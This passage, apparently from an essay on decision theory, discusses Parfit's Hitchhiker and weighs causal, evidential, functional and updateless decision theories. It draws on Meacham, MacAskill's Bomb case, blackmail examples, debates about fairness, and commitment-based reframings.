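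Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, much as Greene said of courts and bonds. To say that she would have been fine if she could bind herself is only to say that she would have been fine in some other situation. Meacham would excuse a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but he thinks that some theories can avoid these ones. He offers an example, which he calls "committal" decision theory. It ranks strategies as follows:

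CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) · u₀(w)

Here *s* is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem, *w* is a way the world might be, *c₀* gives the agent's initial probabilities on the supposition that she follows *s*, and *u₀* gives her initial values. She should do what the best strategy assigns to her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, and under this rule the traveller pays. Meacham stresses that she need not have made any earlier commitment, and he uses this point to distinguish his proposal from Gauthier's and McClennen's.

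One objection is that she shouldn't rely on her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. Meacham answers that the strategy already takes account of what she learns, since it can assign one act to the desert and another to the town. If the objection is that a reasonable agent maximises expected utility by her current beliefs, he thinks it assumes the standard theory he is questioning. This seems a fair reply, but his proposal has other problems. He leaves open whether the initial beliefs are the ones she started with or the ones she should have had before seeing any evidence. He also admits that, on his theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

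Parfit's view also poses a problem for the argument from reflective consistency. He accepted that S might require people to stop believing it, but denied that this made S false. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses. That preference is reasonable, particularly for someone designing an agent that can rewrite itself, but it does not show that Parfit was wrong to judge the disposition and the payment separately.

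### Is it ever better not to know?

Yudkowsky and Soares give another argument, about the value of information. Economists commonly assume that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore what she learns. An agent who follows EDT breaks this rule in the problem with transparent boxes. If she sees that box B is full, she will take both boxes, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will probably leave box B empty. She would therefore pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see the money, leaving the $1,000 would be evidence that box B is full, and so she would take only box B.

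The same thing would happen to the hitchhiker if she had to decide whether to pay without knowing if she had been rescued. Deciding to pay would then be excellent evidence that the driver had taken her, so a follower of EDT would pay. Once she looks out of the window and sees the town, she refuses. A follower of FDT pays in both cases, so she has no reason to avoid looking.

This is a good argument against EDT, but a weaker one against CDT. A blindfolded follower of CDT would still refuse, because the rescue has already either happened or not, so paying cannot cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the simpler point that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want. They think this is why the arguments about binding and information have force.

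### Can someone who would refuse be in town at all?

The traveller may still object that she is already safe, so it is too late for a policy to help her. One reply is that she is safe only because she will pay. If the driver never makes mistakes about who will pay, nobody who would refuse reaches town. "I am in town, and I will refuse" then describes an impossible situation, so she cannot count on saving $1,000 by refusing.

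*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) explains why this makes the case hard to state. If the driver predicts perfectly, it is contradictory to suppose that a person who never pays is in town. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it follows both that she is better off for refusing and that she is worse off.

The difficulty disappears if the driver can err even slightly. Suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A person who would refuse to pay can then be in town without contradiction, because the driver may have drawn a 1. If the driver is 99% accurate, one in every hundred refusers reaches town and ends up $1,000 richer than a payer who was rescued. Since her situation is possible, a defender of paying can only point out to her that most people who reason as she does are dead.

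The reply is limited even when the driver predicts perfectly. If such a driver has brought the traveller to town, it follows that she will pay, but not that she has a good reason to. Parfit made a similar point about people whose character leaves them unable to refuse.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such problems can be stated without contradiction if the predictor responds to the agent's decision rule rather than to the decision she ends up making. The driver then predicts what the hitchhiker would do if she found herself in town. That question has an answer even if he leaves her behind, just as a building can have a fire procedure even if it never has a fire. This is also the natural way to understand the story, since he has to decide before she gets to town.

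### What makes the difference

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. Its followers count dependence that is not causal, and they compare policies without first taking their observations as given. MacDermott and colleagues separated these differences using "mechanised" causal graphs, which are diagrams of cause and effect that include the agent's decision rule as well as her act. They call theories that have the second difference "updateless" and all others "updateful".

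They compared six theories on the transparent boxes and on a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In the second problem, both players run the same source code, so they will make the same choice, but neither can affect the other.

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Leave the $1,000 | Defect |
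| Updateless EDT | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |
| FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories recommend leaving the $1,000, and none of the updateful ones do. Non-causal dependence matters only against the twin, where updateless CDT still recommends defecting. If the hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, a traveller can accept an entirely causal picture of the world and still pay. She already has her decision rule in the desert, where it affects what the driver sees in her face through ordinary causation.

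This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's statement that a timeless agent pays "even without the updateless feature". The disagreement may be partly about what counts as updating. His timeless agent supposes that if she refused, she would have died in the desert, so she does not hold her arrival in town fixed. The updateful version of FDT in the table does hold the observation fixed, and agents who follow it take both boxes.

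The result makes the case for paying less dependent on the most speculative part of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to use observation and experiment to work out which things subjunctively depend on which. To pay, the traveller doesn't need to know this, but she does need a reason to choose as though she had not yet learned that she is safe. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (LessWrong is the online forum where Dai published his theory) suggests that this reason may lie outside decision theory. The post compares choosing this way to "cooperating with your past self", and holds that this framing gives the same recommendations while seeming much less strange.

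## Does knowing that you are already safe settle the matter?

A traveller who chooses as if she did not yet know she is safe disregards the most important thing she knows. Many causal decision theorists think this is a mistake, and that the mistake becomes obvious when the price is higher than $1,000.

### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option would yield, she should take the option with the highest utility. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and such an agent has none. Once in town, the traveller knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so under this principle she should refuse. One could object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill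 answers that people can treat their evidence as certain, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

Someone who already thinks the traveller should pay will probably reject the principle. MacAskill therefore adds a case, Bomb, in which breaking it has a much worse result. An agent who is the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

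CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, for the same reason that it recommends paying the driver. People who would take Left almost always find it empty and save $100. If avoiding death by the bomb is worth *V* dollars to the agent, the policy of taking Left costs her *V*/10²⁴ on average, while the policy of taking Right costs about $100. Judged in advance, Left is therefore the better policy if *V* is below 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars, even though an agent who sees the bomb knows that taking Left will kill her.

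### Can one pay the driver and reject the bomb?

People who follow these two policies lose out in different circumstances. Of every hundred travellers who would pay, 99 reach town, and they owe the $1,000 because the driver judged them correctly. People who would take Left see a bomb only when the predictor has misjudged them. The payer's policy has just saved her life, whereas the person looking at the bomb would have been better off with the other policy. It is therefore natural to want to accept paying but reject taking Left.

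Neither of the main principles in the dispute allows the agent both to pay the driver and to avoid the bomb. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should avoid the bomb but also refuse to pay the driver. Under the best policy ex ante, she should pay the driver but also take the bomb. A test like the one in Gauthier's later work would separate the cases, because the agent would follow a policy only if doing so left her better off than she would have been without it. The traveller passes this test because she would otherwise have died in the desert. The person facing the bomb would otherwise have lost only $100, so she fails it, much like a country whose threat has failed.

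But this compromise gives up the argument from policies. If an agent would switch to Right on seeing a bomb, the predictor will foresee it, and the agent will nearly always find a bomb and pay $100. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to compromise in a similar blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that the victim will pay, and wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing therefore costs $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

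Many people can see some sense in refusing blackmailers, which makes the verdict on the bomb look less isolated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees no sense in refusing in a case he describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

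The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a harder case for the compromise in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026). Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and waking is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years. FDT implies that you should cut off your leg, since that policy is better ex ante unless losing the leg is almost as bad as never waking. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because you are already awake.

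This seems a stronger objection to paying the driver than the bomb is. The predictor has judged you correctly, you have already had the thirty years of life that the policy gave you, and all that remains is to cut off your leg. The compromise therefore recommends cutting it off too. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg has to find another difference between the cases. One is that the driver gets $1,000 and stopped for that reason, while nobody gains from the loss of the leg. Gauthier could use this difference, because his early theory was about keeping mutually beneficial agreements. It is less useful to someone who defends paying only on the grounds of the traveller's own interests and the best policy, since neither depends on whether the predictor gains.

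### Does it matter how she got there?

Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's essay, objects to the way Bomb is set up. He thinks a decision problem should include a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should judge agents by how they do in the whole construction. MacAskill starts with an agent who can already see the bomb, but the error rate implies that someone who would take Left would almost never be in that position. Demski compares a Left-taker who does end up there to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

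The requirement is reasonable, and Parfit's Hitchhiker easily meets it because the story begins in the desert. The comparison with gambling is less convincing, because the person facing the bomb can still take Right, while a gambler can't change the dice once they have fallen. She is more like someone who has lost an unenforceable bet and is deciding whether to pay, which is close to the hitchhiker's question. A causal decision theorist can also accept the history and deny that it matters now. Schwarz replied to a similar objection that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right.

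Another defence of FDT is that the agent may not know whether she is real. If the predictor simulated someone looking at a bomb, she might be that simulation, in which case taking Left would leave the box empty for the real person. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether this uncertainty could lead a follower of CDT to the ex ante best policy. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the defence depends on what the agent cares about. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that taking Left makes no difference to her if she is a simulation and kills her if she is real, so she should take Right.

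This defence hardly helps in the hitchhiker's case. She would have to think that she might exist only in the driver's imagination. But a driver who reads faces doesn't need to imagine anyone in enough detail for that to be possible, so she can be confident that she is in town.

### Who ends up with more?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT get more of what they want. In support, they suggest that even defenders of other theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill replies that whether her parents would be glad depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed a different theory.

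Schwarz points out that if two travellers are both in town, the one who refuses to pay does better by $1,000. The payer does better on average only if one also counts that people like her reach town more often. He agrees that it makes sense to count this when it results from the agent's own dispositions, and that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over their lives if they followed FDT. But he prefers to test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right test.

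Greene starts from the opposite position. He thinks principles that privilege the present are attractive mainly when people don't consider their practical results. He would judge theories of rationality by how reliably they help agents achieve their goals, given what the agents believe. His own proposal, "inceptive maximization", is to follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. It supports paying the driver, but it also seems to support taking the bomb, so its average success has to outweigh how bad that choice looks.

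Any theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Their example of an unfair problem involves an "alphabetical" decision theory, which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make this theory's followers rich by rewarding them for using it, but we would learn nothing from that about how to decide. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker cares only whether the traveller will pay, not how she decides.

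Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes anybody who does the same thing as a copy of a particular FDT follower. The punishment depends only on how people act, yet that follower always loses. MacAskill finds it weak to argue that FDT does best in a class of problems nobody can define, especially without explaining why that class matters. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box. She could make the same complaint about Parfit's Hitchhiker, because wealth in town depends on a rescue the hitchhiker can no longer affect.

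*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a more exact condition: an agent's decision theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. If this condition holds and the relevant beliefs are correct, CDT provably does better than EDT on the paper's measure of performance. Read strictly, the condition seems to exclude Parfit's Hitchhiker, because the traveller's way of deciding affects the driver in the desert, before the traveller does anything in town. So one natural definition of fairness includes the case and another excludes it, and they differ over the feature that makes paying advantageous.

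Demski states more cleanly what UDT achieves. He represents a problem as a tree of chance events and one person's choices. UDT selects the plan with the highest expected value from the start of the tree, even if that plan isn't best from every later point. Such trees cannot represent someone who punishes people for the theory they follow, whatever they choose, so there is no need to define fairness. This makes the claim that UDT does best precise and true. But a causal decision theorist thinks a plan should be best from later points too, so she can accept Demski's result and still refuse to pay.

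MacAskill has another objection to judging choices by the agent's earlier beliefs. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. It would be silly to choose avocado because it once looked better. Demski replies that the best policy was always to choose whichever she turned out to like. This is right, and it shows that UDT does not ignore evidence in general. It can depart from ordinary updating when what she would do after seeing something also affects how likely she is to see it, as in Bomb and Parfit's Hitchhiker, or what she would receive if a coin landed the other way, as in Dai's example.

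### What depends on her decision?

A different objection is that FDT often gives no definite advice. To follow FDT, an agent has to distinguish things that compute the same function as she does from things that are merely correlated with her decision. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which is which. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators are running different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which meaning is correct.

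He also points out that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. If the driver had noticed that Scots tend to pay and the English do not, FDT would seem to treat his prediction as a mere correlation and recommend refusing to pay. Schwarz objects that FDT asks what would be true if a mathematical function had an output that it does not have, and mathematicians normally allow any conclusion to follow from a false assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a good account of such reasoning. They consider this a technical difficulty, since mathematicians manage to reason about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

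Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that, without such an account, FDT gives almost no recommendations. A July 2026 reply on the Alignment Forum proposed avoiding the deep question by having an agent start with what CDT recommends and depart from it only if she can find and check a useful correspondence between her decision and something else in the world. The two calculators then count as equivalent because anyone can translate between them. This would give definite advice in simple cases, but the advice would depend on how good the agent is at finding correspondences.

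The objection is much weaker against UDT, at least for the hitchhiker. Demski says that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term, and that UDT illustrates the main idea more concretely. To compare the two policies in the desert, the traveller needs to know only that the driver will probably rescue her if she would pay and probably leave her if she would not, which is given in the story. She doesn't need to know whether his brain computes the same function as hers. But the objection applies to Dai's original version of UDT, which refers to "equivalent" algorithms. Demski also accepts that UDT still has problems with several players and with uncertainty about logic.

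UDT must also specify the point from which the agent judges her policies. This matters especially if she judges them by what they cause. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. If she judges her policies from any time after her birth, CDT still recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. If the driver judged the traveller by something fixed when she was born, resolving in the desert to pay him would not cause him to stop. In the usual story he reads her face, so this problem doesn't arise.

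### Being a payer without approving of the payment

MacAskill thinks a "global" version of CDT is a better way to keep what is attractive about FDT. On this view, the right act, character or rule is the one that causes the best results, and the same standard applies to anything else one might evaluate. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, he says, the traveller should be someone who pays, but she acts irrationally when she does. This is close to Parfit's view, although MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because the act itself is simply irrational.

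On this view, FDT and CDT are answers to different questions. MacAskill thinks CDT is a theory for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best. He adds that if we're deciding what to code into an AI, the answer will be messier than any of these theories, because it depends on the AI's circumstances and computing power.

Demski replies that separating the questions does not remove the conflict. If one can evaluate anything, one can evaluate the output of the traveller's decision procedure when she is in town, and the best output is "pay". Under the global theory, that output would then be right and the act it produces would be wrong. This is awkward, though not contradictory, for a traveller who wants to know what to do. MacAskill could answer that she is asking about an act, so she should refuse to pay, although she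 will not follow this advice if she has become the right sort of person.

Schwarz suggests another way to get good results, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail, and someone who cares about her fellow prisoner will not betray him. He says that to make a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. Such desires may well explain why real people pay their debts to strangers. But the suggestion doesn't answer the original question, because the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker has no such desires.

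Concern for the driver might not give her a reason to pay. If she values a dollar for him as much as a dollar for herself, paying him $1,000 makes no difference by her own standards. She would need to care more about him than about herself, think that he needs the money more, or value keeping her word.

Under the proposal to treat these choices as a form of commitment, also from July 2026, she keeps her desires as they are and commits now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. In town she pays because of that commitment, and she can agree with the causal decision theorist that paying is irrational. The same commitment would oblige her to take the bomb, which the post presents as a tragic act of loyalty to one's past self.

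This leaves causal decision theorists little to object to, since most already accept that it can be rational to bind oneself. It also requires the traveller to have committed before the driver looks at her face, whereas UDT would have her pay even if she had never thought about it. According to the post, people can commit themselves this way, just as someone can decide at night to get up early and then do so despite wanting to stay in bed. Parfit's narrator could not make such a commitment without first becoming a different sort of person.
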